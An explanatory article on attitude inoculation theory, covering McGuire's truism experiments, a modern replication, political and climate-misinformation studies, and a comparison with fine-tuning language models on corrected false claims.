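# Attitude inoculation in people and in language models

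## What does it mean to inoculate a belief, or a language model?

Attitude inoculation is a theory in social psychology about how people resist attempts to change their beliefs. It holds that people who meet a weak attack on a belief, together with a refutation of that attack, give up less of the belief when they later meet a stronger attack. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the theory around 1961 and named it by analogy with vaccination. An obituary, *William James McGuire (1925–2007)* (2008), ranks him as the leading researcher on the psychology of persuasion for several decades. Work on the theory continues, and Dartmouth's announcement of *The Handbook of Inoculation Theory and Practice* (2026) describes the book as the first handbook devoted entirely to it. Computer scientists have also applied the vaccine comparison to language models, the programs behind chatbots,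 hoping to make them less likely to repeat falsehoods.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, worked with University of Illinois students and health beliefs that almost all of them shared, such as "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible." In one condition, students first read a message of about 600 words. It said that the belief was obviously true but that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it, then named two arguments from such attacks and spent a paragraph refuting each. A second message of the same length claimed that modern research was beginning to show the belief to be somewhat fallacious, and developed two arguments against it in detail. For some students these were the two arguments that the first message had refuted, and for others they were new. Finally, the students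 rated their agreement with the belief on a 15-point scale. Another of the beliefs was that everyone should see a doctor once a year, and the arguments against it included the claims that yearly visits would overwhelm medical facilities and turn people into hypochondriacs.

More than sixty years later, in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) proposed model immunization, a procedure for language models that they trace to McGuire's theory. They collected false claims, like "vaccines cause autism," that fact-checkers had already debunked, marked each one as false, attached a correction, and trained several models further on this collection mixed with truthful material. They then counted how many false claims from outside the collection the models rejected.

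In outline, both procedures present a harmless version first and the real thing later. Comparing them further requires a few terms and some idea of how a language model works.

### Attitudes, persuasion and misinformation

*Chapter 5 Attitudes, Behavior, and Persuasion*, from an open textbook, defines an attitude as a "relatively enduring evaluation" of something, such as a person, product or social group. The students in McGuire's experiments reported how far they agreed with a statement, which is closer to what most people would call a belief. Writers on inoculation use "attitude" loosely to cover both. Persuasion is the attempt to change an attitude with a message, and resistance is how little the attitude changes in response.

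The theory depends on the difference between how strongly people hold a belief and how well it resists attack. A student may agree as strongly as a questionnaire allows that people should brush their teeth after meals, yet have no reply when someone attacks the idea. In McGuire's view this is normal for beliefs that nobody disputes, which people hold very confidently but are very easily talked out of. Researchers therefore have to attack a belief to find out how resistant it is, because a questionnaire about it will not show this.

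Misinformation is false or misleading content that someone presents as true. It overlaps only partly with persuasion, since a sound argument can persuade and a false claim can mislead people who had no prior attitude on the matter. So resistance to persuasion is not the same as accuracy. After McGuire's experiment, the experimenters told the students that the messages were propaganda, written without necessarily considering the evidence. Even the refutations relied on what McGuire called "purportedly" factual information. A student who still favoured toothbrushing after the attack had shown only resistance. Raza and colleagues, by contrast, measure success by accuracy, since they want the model to reject false claims. Much of the later debate about inoculation, in people and in machines, is about whether a treatment that produces resistance also produces accuracy.

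### McGuire's vaccine

McGuire compared some beliefs to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy so far but has no defences against disease. These beliefs, which he called cultural truisms, are so widely shared that people have almost never heard anyone attack them. He thought people help to maintain this isolation by avoiding messages that contradict their beliefs, a tendency psychologists call selective exposure.

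The weakened germ corresponds to an argument against the belief, weakened by the refutation that comes with it. Without the refutation, the argument would correspond to the disease. The weakened argument must be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that it changes the belief it was supposed to protect. In another paper in the same series, McGuire wrote that the counterarguments should be presented in a form that stimulates the person's defences "without overcoming" them.

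In McGuire's account, the immune response has two parts. First, the person notices that the belief is open to attack. Later researchers call this threat; McGuire spoke of "shock value". The person then looks for reasons to hold the belief and gets some practice in defending it, which the holder of a truism has never needed before. Producing one's own arguments against a hostile message is known as counterarguing. The later infection is a strong attack that the person cannot avoid, like the second message about toothbrushing.

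McGuire called a message that only lists arguments for a belief a supportive defence, and he expected it to fail. It is more like vitamins than a vaccine, because it contains no argument against the belief to act as the germ. A reader who is already sure that toothbrushing is good finds the message obvious and makes little use of it. In McGuire's theory, good reasons are of little use until something has alarmed the person enough to want them.

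According to McGuire, a refutation makes the arguments it answers less plausible and also provokes the believer into finding further support. This distinction matters for the comparison with language models. The first effect can be explained without the vaccine analogy, since a student who reads why an argument is wrong and meets the same argument ten minutes later may simply remember the answer. Only the second effect resembles immunity, in which the body produces something the injection did not contain. McGuire therefore varied the arguments in the later attack. Researchers now call the condition refutational-same when the attack repeats the refuted arguments and refutational-different when it uses new ones. The refutational-different condition is the better test of the vaccine analogy.

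Specialists in inoculation theory have also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. A healthy body makes antibodies automatically when it meets a virus, but people have to be motivated to produce refutations. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, discusses this mismatch and thinks the comparison has still helped the theory more than it has hurt it, partly because it kept attention on the need for some motivating force. Others have extended the comparison well beyond what McGuire had in mind in 1961. In ProSocial World's *The Analogy of/and Inoculation Theory to Mental Immunity* (2022), the counterarguments a person can generate become "psychological antibodies", reminders become booster shots, and people who talk about what they have learned spread herd immunity. These extensions are good sources of hypotheses, but the resemblance to medicine is not evidence for any of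 them, and each needs to be tested separately.

### Two places to change a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute the probability of every possible next token. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A language model's output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. The models that Raza and colleagues worked with, which are small by current standards, have between 3.8 and 8 billion weights. The prompt is all the text the model is given at that moment: the user's question, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and the conversation so far.

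Suppose a user asks a model whether people should brush their teeth after every meal, and the model answers yes. The user then pastes in the attack that McGuire's students read and asks again. The answer may change because the model now computes it from different text, but the model's weights stay the same. If the user asks the original question in a fresh conversation, the model starts from where it was before the attack. (Some services store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, but those notes are just more prompt.) An experimenter can't reset a student this way, because what she read in the first half of the session stays with her, in some form, during the second half and afterward.

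Anyone inoculating a model therefore has a choice that McGuire did not have. They can put a warning or a refuted argument in the prompt, where it affects only that conversation. Or the developer can change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more probable. In model immunization, the program penalises the model for reproducing or endorsing a false claim and rewards it for correcting the claim or declining to go along with it. The change then applies to every later conversation, including those about other topics. Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

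The closest thing to an attitude that we can observe directly in a language model is its stated belief, the answer it gives when asked. We can measure how well a model resists persuasion without deciding whether its answers reflect conviction.

Several parts of the vaccine comparison change when it is applied to language models. For Raza and colleagues, the weakened germ is a falsehood that carries a label and a correction, and the immune response is learned rejection. McGuire's germ was an argument against something the student believed, whereas theirs is a claim that the model might repeat. McGuire used "dose" to mean the strength of the attack, but Raza and colleagues use it for the share of false claims in the fine-tuning text, which they put at 5 to 10 per cent.

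The largest change is that a language model has not grown up in a germ-free environment. It learned from enormous quantities of web text, and the case for immunizing it rests on the premise that it has already picked up the habits of misinformation, such as invented citations and vague appeals to what "some experts believe". In McGuire's terms, such a model already has the disease. Inoculation researchers call treating people who already hold the unwanted belief therapeutic inoculation. Compton notes that it upsets the usual account of how threat works, because an argument that would alarm one person reassures another who already agrees with it. Model immunization looks closer to therapeutic inoculation than to the toothbrushing experiment.

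### What "the same mechanism" could mean

The claim that inoculation works on models as it does on people can be about the result, the ingredients of the treatment, or the causal process in the recipient. These are independent enough that the comparison needs a separate test for each.

To say that a treatment inoculates a person or a model means, at minimum, that later attacks succeed less often after the treatment than without it. An experimenter can check this by giving the same attack to treated and untreated recipients. But many other things could produce the same result. A student who skims the attack without taking it in will resist it, and so will a model that has learned to disagree with everything. A fair test of this result therefore also has to check whether the recipient still accepts true claims and good arguments.

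The treatment's ingredients are a warning that an attack is coming, a weak form of the attack, and a refutation, and one can check for them by reading the treatment. Compton gives an example of each as researchers write them for human readers. The forewarning tells readers that they have the right position and that "people will try to change your mind". The refuted argument is that the data are faulty, which readers are told opponents will claim, and the reply is that scientists have analysed the data again and again. Anybody can paste these sentences into a prompt word for word, so a prompt can match the human treatment exactly. Model immunization matches it in part, since its examples contain the attack and the refutation but no warning that more attacks are coming. Matching ingredients does not show that a model has been inoculated, however, just as a vaccine injected into a doll has all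 its ingredients but produces no immunity.

The process is the chain of causes that leads from the treatment to the result. On McGuire's account, the treatment alarms people, and the alarm motivates them to prepare arguments before the attack comes. Compton insists that threat is an effect on the reader, whereas forewarning is a feature of the message, and a message can produce threat without an explicit warning. Researchers therefore have to examine the recipient, not just the treatment, to establish the process. For instance, they can count the counterarguments people come up with after an inoculation message, or examine what a model writes before it answers and test whether the protection survives when that step is removed.

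Simpler processes might explain what happens in a model. With a refutation in its prompt, a model might only be repeating the refutation. After fine-tuning, it might have learned to reject sentences of a certain style, which is more or less what Raza and colleagues want, since they target the linguistic patterns of misinformation as well as particular claims. Neither process requires anything like noticing that a belief is vulnerable, but the student who merely remembers the answer doesn't need to notice this either, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks. The comparison is also difficult because psychologists have not finished explaining the human process. Compton reports that scholars now dispute what threat is and how much it matters, and that a few have questioned whether it belongs in the process at all.

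Applying lessons about inoculating people to models, or the reverse, is justified only if both involve the same process. ProSocial World, for example, recommends boosters for people because people forget what they learned or lose the motivation to defend themselves. A model's weights do not deteriorate between conversations. Raza and colleagues also call for boosters, but because new falsehoods keep appearing that the training did not cover. Findings about how soon people need a reminder would therefore not help a developer decide how often to retrain a model to cover new falsehoods.

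## What did McGuire's experiments show?

One of the earliest attempts to study resistance to persuasion came out of the Second World War, when the US Army hired the psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues to find out how to convince soldiers that the war would not end soon. They compared a one-sided message, which argued only that the war would be long, with a two-sided message, which also gave the opposing arguments. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a master's thesis that reviews this work and McGuire's, reports that the two-sided message changed more minds among people who disagreed at first and among the educated. The one-sided message did better only with uneducated listeners who already favoured its conclusion.

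In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine, who had worked with Hovland, and Irving Janis found that two-sided messages gave people significantly more resistance to later propaganda on the opposite side than one-sided messages did. A two-sided message contains both reasons for a position and replies to objections, so it was unclear whether the replies alone produced the resistance or the reasons were needed too. McGuire put the reasons into one message, the supportive defence, and the replies into another, the refutational defence, and spent the next few years comparing them.

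### Beliefs that nobody attacks

McGuire tested his defences on cultural truisms because his explanation of why people yield to persuasion applied most clearly to them. People who hold a truism have neither a motive to defend it nor practice in doing so. A supportive defence gives them material but no motive to use it, whereas a refutational defence gives them both. Nearly every prediction in the series of experiments follows from this distinction.

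Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, gives a further reason for the choice. Evidence on whether people avoid opposing messages was contradictory, so McGuire looked for beliefs that most people had never heard attacked, whatever the reason. After much pretesting, he found such beliefs about health. More than 75 per cent of the students he tested marked the highest point on a 15-point scale for statements such as "Mental illness is not contagious" and for the benefits of penicillin, yearly chest X-rays and toothbrushing after meals.

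The students did turn out to be poor at defending their beliefs. In the first experiment, McGuire asked some of them to write their own defensive arguments. According to Foster, about half of those without an outline wrote one argument or none, and those with an outline mostly reworded it.

Foster, however, doubted that truisms are as sheltered as McGuire supposed. In a pilot study, she gave second-year psychology students five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements. She counted a statement as a truism if at least 75 per cent of the students strongly agreed with it. They wrote an average of two to three arguments against each truism, and about as many against the more disputed statements. Foster concluded that McGuire had underestimated his students' ability to defend truisms. But her students were attacking the truisms rather than defending them. Someone can easily think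 of an objection to yearly chest X-rays and have no answer to it, and many of Foster's students shifted their views towards the objections they had just written. Her result does count against the stricter idea that people are unfamiliar with the objections.

### The first experiment

McGuire and Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. Their participants were introductory psychology students who had to take part in at least one experiment. The researchers hid their interest in persuasion by presenting the sessions as a test of analytical thinking.

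In the first session, students worked through supportive and refutational defences of several truisms, with a different kind of defence for each. The researchers also varied how much work the students did. Some read an essay, some read it and underlined the crucial clauses, some wrote an essay from an outline, and some wrote one without an outline. In the written refutational version, the sheet gave the truism and a one-sentence argument against it, and the student wrote the reply.

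Two days later the students read a three-paragraph attack on each defended truism. It used the same arguments the refutational defence had answered. They then marked their beliefs on the 15-point scale, on which 1 to 3 meant "definitely false", 7 to 9 "uncertain" and 13 to 15 "definitely true". For comparison, the researchers measured belief in truisms they had attacked without any defence, and in truisms they had neither defended nor attacked.

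Mean belief was 12.62 among students who received neither an attack nor a defence, and 6.64 among those who received an attack but no defence. Three paragraphs had moved the mean from the edge of "definitely true" to between "probably false" and "uncertain", which strongly supports the idea that truisms are fragile.

The difference between these two means, 5.98 points, is the damage that an undefended attack did. To find out how much of the damage a defence prevented, we subtract the attack-only mean from the mean of the defended group and divide the result by 5.98. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the attack did nothing, and a score of zero would mean that the defence did nothing. The supportive defence left students at 7.39, so it prevented (7.39 − 6.64) / 5.98, or about 13 per cent of the damage. The refutational defence left them at 10.32, which works out at about 62 per cent.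 (Vinson's prose gives 10.22, but the four versions in his table average 10.32.)

The results for each version, calculated from the means that Vinson gives, look like this:

| What the student did | Supportive: belief after attack | Damage prevented | Refutational: belief after attack | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 7.47 | 14% | 11.51 | 81% |
| Read and underlined | 7.63 | 17% | 11.13 | 75% |
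| Wrote from an outline | 7.94 | 22% | 9.19 | 43% |
| Wrote without an outline | 6.53 | none | 9.46 | 47% |
| All four versions | 7.39 | 13% | 10.32 | 62% |

The difference between the refutational group and the attack-only group, which had no defence, was highly significant. The supportive group did not differ significantly from the attack-only group.

Both defences raised belief before the attack, and the supportive one raised it more. Students who had received the supportive defence averaged about 14.3, against 13.9 for the refutational defence. After the attack, the supportive group lost almost seven points, more than the undefended group lost. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. A campaign that tested its messages by asking people how strongly they agreed before any attack would choose the supportive defence, even though it protects belief less well.

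The attack repeated the arguments that the refutational defence had answered, so the 62 per cent might have come only from people remembering those answers. McGuire's next experiments therefore used different arguments in the attack.

### Does the protection cover new arguments?

In a second experiment of 1961, Papageorgis and McGuire predicted "a generalized immunization effect", meaning that refuting some arguments against a belief would also protect it against others (abstract quoted in the Real Good Center's *Inoculation and prebunking*). They gave two reasons. Seeing some attacks refuted might make any attack on the same belief less impressive, and learning that the belief was vulnerable might lead students to look for support for it.

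Students read a refutational defence and faced the attack a week later. For one group the attack repeated the refuted arguments (refutational-same), and for another it used new ones (refutational-different). Without a defence, belief fell from 13.23 to 5.73. In the refutational-different group it fell to 8.70, a drop about 40 per cent smaller, and this group did not differ significantly from the refutational-same group. Because the refutational-different group had not read answers to the new arguments, remembering those answers could not explain their resistance, so this result was the first good evidence for something like immunity.

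Papageorgis and McGuire also investigated how the protection worked. They had students rate the credibility of the attack's arguments on a scale with a maximum of 70. Undefended students gave a rating of 53.69. Both refutational groups gave significantly lower ratings, 45.20 in the refutational-same group, so refuting some arguments had made students more sceptical of others. To test McGuire's explanation that people build up their own defences, the researchers then asked students to write down arguments against the attack. Defended students wrote a few more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p < .20). High-school teachers rated the quality of the arguments, and the defended students did only slightly better, at 3.19 against 3.01 out of 5. Vinson points out that these teachers had no training in judging arguments. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support to the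 claim that protection spreads to new arguments than to McGuire's explanation.

In a later experiment, McGuire did not find that protection spread to new arguments. This study, the source of the toothbrushing messages, gave 168 students the defence and the attack in a single two-hour session. Mean belief was 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. Students who had just read a refutational defence averaged 12.16 when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, so the defence prevented almost 90 per cent of the damage. When the attack used new arguments, they averaged 9.96, almost the same as students with no defence.

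The same experiment addressed the question that Lumsdaine and Janis had left open. Some students read both a supportive and a refutational defence. Against the arguments they had seen refuted, the supportive message added nothing. Against new arguments, the supportive message alone prevented about a quarter of the damage (not a statistically reliable amount) and the refutational message alone prevented none, but the two together prevented about half. McGuire had predicted this. He thought the refutation gives students a reason to care about supporting arguments, which the supportive message then provides. However, students with two defences had also read twice as much, and McGuire did not include a group that read two supportive messages.

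The experiments did not confirm McGuire's predictions about order. He expected the supportive message to work better after the refutational one, once the student was alarmed, but found only trivial differences. He also gave some students the defence after the attack, expecting it to work better because the attack would already have shaken them. The means were slightly higher when the defence came second, but the difference was not reliable. These results fit poorly with the vaccine comparison, since the timing of a vaccine matters a great deal. McGuire thought that a few minutes might be too short an interval for the order to matter.

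### Reading against writing

In their first experiment, McGuire and Papageorgis expected reading a defence to protect students' beliefs better than writing one, and it did (p < .001). Writing might motivate students more, but they had so little to say that it left them with less material. The advantage of reading was larger for the refutational defence than for the supportive one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

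McGuire's theory implies that writing a refutation (the active defence) should protect a student better than reading one (the passive defence) when the attack uses new arguments, and worse when it repeats the old ones. Reading a complete refutation gives her answers to objections that a new attack won't raise, and these may leave her feeling safe. If she has to write the refutation herself, she will answer some objections badly or not at all, which gives her a stronger reason to look for support.

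McGuire tested this in a 1961 experiment on active and passive defences and found the predicted reversal (p < .02). He also predicted and found that combining reading with writing helped the refutational-same defence more than the refutational-different one. The reversal is hard to explain by memory, because remembered answers don't help against new arguments, whether the student read or wrote those answers. But the reversal does not show that alarm was responsible, since practice in composing replies might carry over to new objections without any alarm.

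Later researchers mostly dropped the writing task. *Inoculation Theory* (Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues, 2020), a review for US military planners, reports that most studies found active refutation less effective than passive refutation, but it omits the case in which McGuire found writing more effective.

### How long does it last?

In the single-session study, the defence did not protect students against new arguments, and this led McGuire to a new hypothesis. A student who has just learned that her belief is vulnerable might need time to find arguments for it, especially if she has never had to defend it. If so, protection against new arguments should grow for a while after the defence, then decline as her motivation to find arguments fades. In the two earlier experiments where the defence had protected against new arguments, the attack came two days or a week later.

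In 1962 McGuire varied the gap directly, using attacks immediately after the defence, two days later and seven days later. His theory gave him a different curve for each defence:

- A supportive defence offers material without a motive, so its small effect should disappear quickly. It was gone within two days, and after a week the supportive group believed no more than students without a defence.
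- A refutational-same defence offers relevant material and a motive, so its effect should decline slowly. After two days the mean was 11.08, only 0.26 lower than at the start and not a significant drop. After seven days the decline was significant.
- A refutational-different defence depends mostly on the motive, so its effect should rise and then fall. Resistance was significantly greater after two days than immediately after the defence, and Vinson reports that McGuire confirmed the predicted rise and fall.

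Treatments rarely grow stronger after a delay, and simple forgetting cannot cause this, so the refutational-different curve is perhaps the most distinctive evidence in the series. However, the curve has only a few time points, and nobody observed the students gathering arguments during those two days.

The size of the protection also varied with the experiment. In another study with no delay, which Vinson cites to McGuire's 1964 review, the attack lowered belief only from 12.54 to 10.47. The refutational-same defence prevented about 60 per cent of that loss and the refutational-different defence about 30 per cent. Neither amount was statistically reliable, although the difference between the two defences was. Across experiments, attacks lowered undefended beliefs by between two and seven and a half points, so raw belief scores from different studies are hard to compare.

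### Warnings and reassurance

If supportive defences fail because students see no need for them, a warning should make them useful. McGuire and Papageorgis tested this in 1962. They warned only some of the students that their beliefs would be attacked. Every student received a supportive, refutational-same or refutational-different defence. The researchers expected the warning to help every group, and the supportive group most, because refutational defences already suggest that a belief can be attacked.

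Students who were warned of the attack ended at 11.67 and the others at 10.93, a significant difference. The warning helped the supportive groups but not the refutational ones, which fits the idea that a refutation works partly as a warning. The result also means the same list of supporting reasons can be nearly useless or fairly useful, depending on whether the reader expects an attack.

Reassurance should have the opposite effect, but McGuire's results were mixed. In an experiment he published with Anderson in 1965, reassuring students before a supportive defence made that defence significantly less effective, while the refutational defences remained effective. In an earlier experiment with refutational-same defences, he varied both threat and reassurance. More threat produced more resistance, as predicted, but so did more reassurance. McGuire explained that reassurance does harm when it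 comes before the threat, because it makes students complacent, and helps when it comes afterwards. The explanation is reasonable, but it relies on an effect of order, and he had tested for one in the single-session study and found none.

### The replication

McGuire's papers report so few statistics that the standard meta-analysis of inoculation research, from 2010, could not include any of his experiments. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) could repeat the first experiment with some of the original texts because McGuire had deposited his messages with a documentation service. The study was a registered report, meaning that the researchers fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance.

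The study began online with 1,331 students at three Dutch universities. The analysis included 679 of them: 233 in the inoculation group, 234 in the supportive group and 212 in the control group. Each student read about two truisms instead of four, and received the same treatment for both. One was McGuire's claim about penicillin, changed to refer to antibiotics, and the other was new: "It is of great importance to invest in education." The students read messages but did no writing. The researchers measured belief straight after the treatment and again after an attack two to seven days later, so they could calculate how much each student's belief had weakened.

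Scores fell by 2.22 points in the control group, 2.40 in the supportive group and 1.40 in the inoculation group. Measured by Cohen's *f*, the inoculation group's advantage was 0.26 over the supportive group and 0.21 over the control group. For two groups, Cohen's *f* is half the gap between their means divided by the typical spread within a group, and by convention 0.1 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.4 large. Fransen and colleagues estimated McGuire's original effects at 0.34 and 0.43, so the advantage over no treatment was about half as large as his.

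In the replication by Fransen and colleagues, inoculation prevented about 27 per cent of the damage, calculated from students' final beliefs as for the 1961 experiment. Measured by the drop in belief, the figure was 37 per cent, because the inoculation group started a little lower than the control group after reading the refuted arguments. McGuire's students who only read the refutational defence avoided 75 to 81 per cent of the damage. Fransen and colleagues say they left out the writing versions because the results were the same for all versions, but in Vinson's table reading worked far better than writing. The replication therefore tested the strongest form of the original treatment and found a much weaker effect.

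The results also differed between the two truisms. For education, inoculated students lost 1.74 points and untreated students lost 3.04. For antibiotics, the only belief taken from McGuire and tested with his own sixty-year-old texts, the losses were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that chance could explain (p = .444). Inoculation still beat the supportive defence on both topics. Fransen and colleagues suspect that the old arguments about antibiotics no longer convince people.

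They also had to leave out 188 students who scored below 10 on at least one belief. Because they measured belief after the treatment, this rule could have removed some students whom the refuted arguments had already unsettled, which would make the inoculation group look better protected than it was. The paper does not report the exclusions by group. Even so, this much larger and better documented study reproduced the main 1961 pattern, that refutation protects a belief better than supporting arguments do.

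### Where McGuire drew the line

McGuire did not claim his findings applied to every belief or kind of attack. His students had to read an authoritative-sounding message full of factual claims, and he thought it risky to extend the results to attacks that people choose to hear, or that come from friends or an authority figure in the room.

McGuire limited his claims to truisms. People who hold a controversial belief already know that others dispute it, so they don't need a refutation to alarm them. He expected them to make better use of supportive defences and to gain less from an added refutation. They might even avoid a refutational message because it would remind them of the strong opposing arguments. His experiments in the early 1960s did not test contested issues, though researchers have since tested inoculation on many of them.

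Later studies found weaker agreement with McGuire's truisms. When Vinson tested the toothbrushing truism in 1978, only 20 of 80 completed scales carried the top mark, compared with more than 75 per cent in McGuire's pretests. In Fransen and colleagues' pilot study, the highest mean for any of McGuire's original truisms was 11.73, below the threshold of 13 they had set. This appears to contradict their statement that the antibiotics claim met the threshold.

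Also in 1978, Pryor and Steinfatt tested strongly held beliefs that were no longer truisms. They expected to repeat McGuire's results, but the supportive defence protected these beliefs as completely as the refutational ones did. Pryor's explanation was that students by then knew arguments on both sides and were motivated enough to use whatever material they got. McGuire had predicted this result in 1961 for beliefs that people know to be in dispute.

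## How did inoculation become prebunking?

McGuire confined his theory to beliefs that nobody attacks, but few of the beliefs that worry campaigners, doctors and governments go unchallenged. Most people have already heard someone claim that climate scientists disagree or that vaccines are dangerous, and some of them agree. To reach these people, researchers applied inoculation to contested issues, and then gave it to people who already held the belief it was meant to prevent. More recently, many researchers have switched from defending particular beliefs to teaching people to recognise manipulation. The approach that resulted from these changes is called prebunking.

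At each step, researchers kept some of McGuire's ingredients and dropped others, and their choices limit what their results can prove.

### Voters in South Dakota

Michael Pfau, a communication researcher, took inoculation into an election campaign. His dissertation, *Inoculation in Political Campaign Communication* (Pfau, 1987), cites nine studies that had tested the theory on controversial topics, but researchers on political communication had ignored it. A candidate can praise himself, attack his opponent or answer his opponent's attacks, but an answer is no use if the attack comes just before polling day. Pfau reasoned that a message preparing supporters in advance would not have this weakness.

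He tested the idea in October 1986, during the US Senate race in South Dakota between the Republican incumbent, James Abdnor, and his Democratic challenger, Tom Daschle. The candidates spent $6.6 million, more than $22 for every vote. By one estimate that October, the average resident had come across more than 300 of their advertisements, so these voters were very far from McGuire's germ-free environment.

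Pfau selected two small residential areas in each of the 43 wards of Sioux Falls and randomly assigned one of each pair to inoculation. Student interviewers visited 341 adults in the treated areas and 392 in the others. The treated voters received a message of about 240 words supporting their preferred candidate. Its first paragraph warned them that the other side might soon make persuasive attacks on him. The rest either answered the points that the later attack would make or defended him on the same topics without answering those points. One to three weeks later, the voters received an attack on the candidate's policies or character. Both campaigns had refused to supply real attack messages because they did not want to commit themselves to a line of attack in August, so the research team wrote the attacks from polls, speeches and advertisements.

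As Pfau had predicted, inoculated voters moved less towards the opponent than voters who were not inoculated, and the effect was greater among people who identified strongly with a party. He also expected inoculation to help Republican loyalists more than Democratic ones, and attacks on character to do more damage than attacks on policy, but the opposite happened in both cases. Because he randomised by neighbourhood, and neighbours often vote alike, the 733 interviews were not fully independent.

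The main result still extends McGuire's theory. He had expected refutations to add less for people who know that others dispute their belief, but they helped Pfau's voters, who did know this. Pfau dropped only one of McGuire's original conditions, that the belief be isolated from opposing views. He kept the existing belief, the warning, the refutation and the delayed attack.

During the 1988 presidential campaign, Pfau and colleagues mailed inoculation messages to voters, a study reported in *Efficacy of inoculation strategies in promoting resistance to political attack messages* (1990). The messages protected voters against attack messages, and the pattern of results favoured inoculation over the usual kind of refutation. This is an early version of the argument for prebunking, that a reply works better if people receive it before the attack.

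Pfau's messages, however, were meant to keep voters loyal to their candidate, regardless of what was true. He wrote matching ones for Abdnor's supporters and Daschle's. Over the next two decades, other researchers used inoculation for varied purposes. Compton's 2024 review covers attempts to keep teenagers from starting to smoke, and to protect students against credit card marketing and viewers against the influence of televised debates. It also covers Jeanetta Sims's unsuccessful attempt in 2016 to protect favourable attitudes to workplace diversity.

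### People who already disagree

Pfau's voters already supported a candidate, and he tried to defend that preference against attack. A health department that wants to protect people from false claims about vaccines has a harder problem, because some of them already believe the claims.

In 2007, Michelle Wood tested inoculation on supporters of agricultural biotechnology, opponents, and people with no clear view. Earlier researchers, including Pfau, had usually matched the message to the participant's opinion. Wood gave everyone the same message, which warned of claims about the health and environmental risks of biotechnology and refuted them. All three groups resisted a later attack on biotechnology better than people who had not been inoculated. Bobi Ivanov and colleagues reported a similar result in 2017 for people who began neutral or opposed.

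For the opponents, "resistance" means something different from what it meant for McGuire. An attack on biotechnology supports what they already think, so a warning of it should not alarm them. If they ended up less hostile than other opponents, the refutation had persuaded them or at least made the attack less convincing. That is useful for changing minds but hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. In 2020 Compton proposed calling the original use of inoculation "prophylactic" to separate it from this "therapeutic" use.

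Therapeutic inoculation keeps the weakened attack and the refutation, but it no longer requires people to already hold the belief that the treatment is meant to protect. Without that belief, they have no reason to feel threatened by the attack. Most misinformation research follows this version because its participants usually hold a mixture of true and false beliefs.

### The climate petition

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues reported the most influential early experiment on misinformation in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). They asked Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The accepted figure is 97 per cent, but the average participant's first estimate was about 72. In the medical analogy, these people were already partly infected.

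To find an effective attack, the researchers first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to rate six common sceptical statements for familiarity and persuasiveness. The statement that scientists do not agree on human-caused climate change rated highest. They took their attack from a real campaign for this view, the Oregon Global Warming Petition Project, whose website claims that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a petition denying that there is evidence of catastrophic warming. John Cook, a researcher on climate misinformation, wrote on the website Skeptical Science that the most shared climate article of 2016 was about this petition.

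The researchers recruited 2,167 participants online for the main study. To hide the experiment's purpose, they told participants that the survey would pick one of 20 media topics at random. Everyone estimated the scientific consensus before and after the messages. Some saw a pie chart showing the 97 per cent figure, some read the petition, and some saw both. Two other groups read an inoculation message between the chart and the petition.

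The general inoculation warned that "some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics" to make scientists seem divided, then repeated that they hardly disagree at all. The detailed version added facts about the petition itself. Its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and fewer than 1 per cent had a background in climate science. The average estimates, in per cent, were as follows:

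| What participants read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant (a word puzzle) | 72.18 | 72.53 | +0.35 |
| Pie chart | 70.58 | 90.30 | +19.72 |
| Petition | 72.04 | 63.05 | −8.99 |
| Pie chart, then petition | 73.48 | 72.99 | −0.51 |
| Pie chart, general inoculation, then petition | 73.29 | 79.76 | +6.47 |
| Pie chart, general and detailed inoculation, then petition | 71.23 | 83.94 | +12.71 |

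Reading the petition cancelled the pie chart's entire effect of about 20 points. By the method used above for McGuire's experiments, the general inoculation prevented about 35 per cent of this loss and the detailed one about 65 per cent. The result for the detailed inoculation is close to the 62 per cent that McGuire and Papageorgis obtained in 1961, although the belief, the measure and the participants were all different.

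Repetition might explain some of the effect that van der Linden and colleagues credit to inoculation. Both inoculation messages repeated that scientists agree, so the inoculated groups read this central fact at least twice, while the comparison group read it once. The study had no group that read the pie chart, then the same fact again without a warning, and then the petition, and no group that received the inoculation without the chart. Participants also completed the whole sequence in one survey, so the detailed inoculation was a refutational-same defence with almost no delay, the condition in which memory alone can explain the most.

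The experiment included people of all political views, and van der Linden and colleagues describe the pattern as strikingly similar across parties, but their own breakdown shows differences. After the pie chart and the petition, Democrats ended 0.57 points above their starting point and independents 1.61 above, but Republicans ended 8.03 below. The petition alone lowered Republicans' scores by 9.03 points, so seeing the chart first gave them little protection. With the general inoculation, they ended 6.92 points above their starting point. On these figures, the inoculation improved the result by about 15 points for Republicans and 4 for Democrats. The six conditions included only 390 Republicans, or about 65 in each, so the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, the people most likely to doubt the consensus gained the most from the treatment.

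Researchers disagree about whom such misinformation harms most. Cook (2019) concludes that climate misinformation mainly affects conservatives and has little or no effect on liberals. In the 2017 experiment, however, the petition alone lowered the estimates of Democrats, independents and Republicans by similar amounts, 8.5 to 9.1 points.

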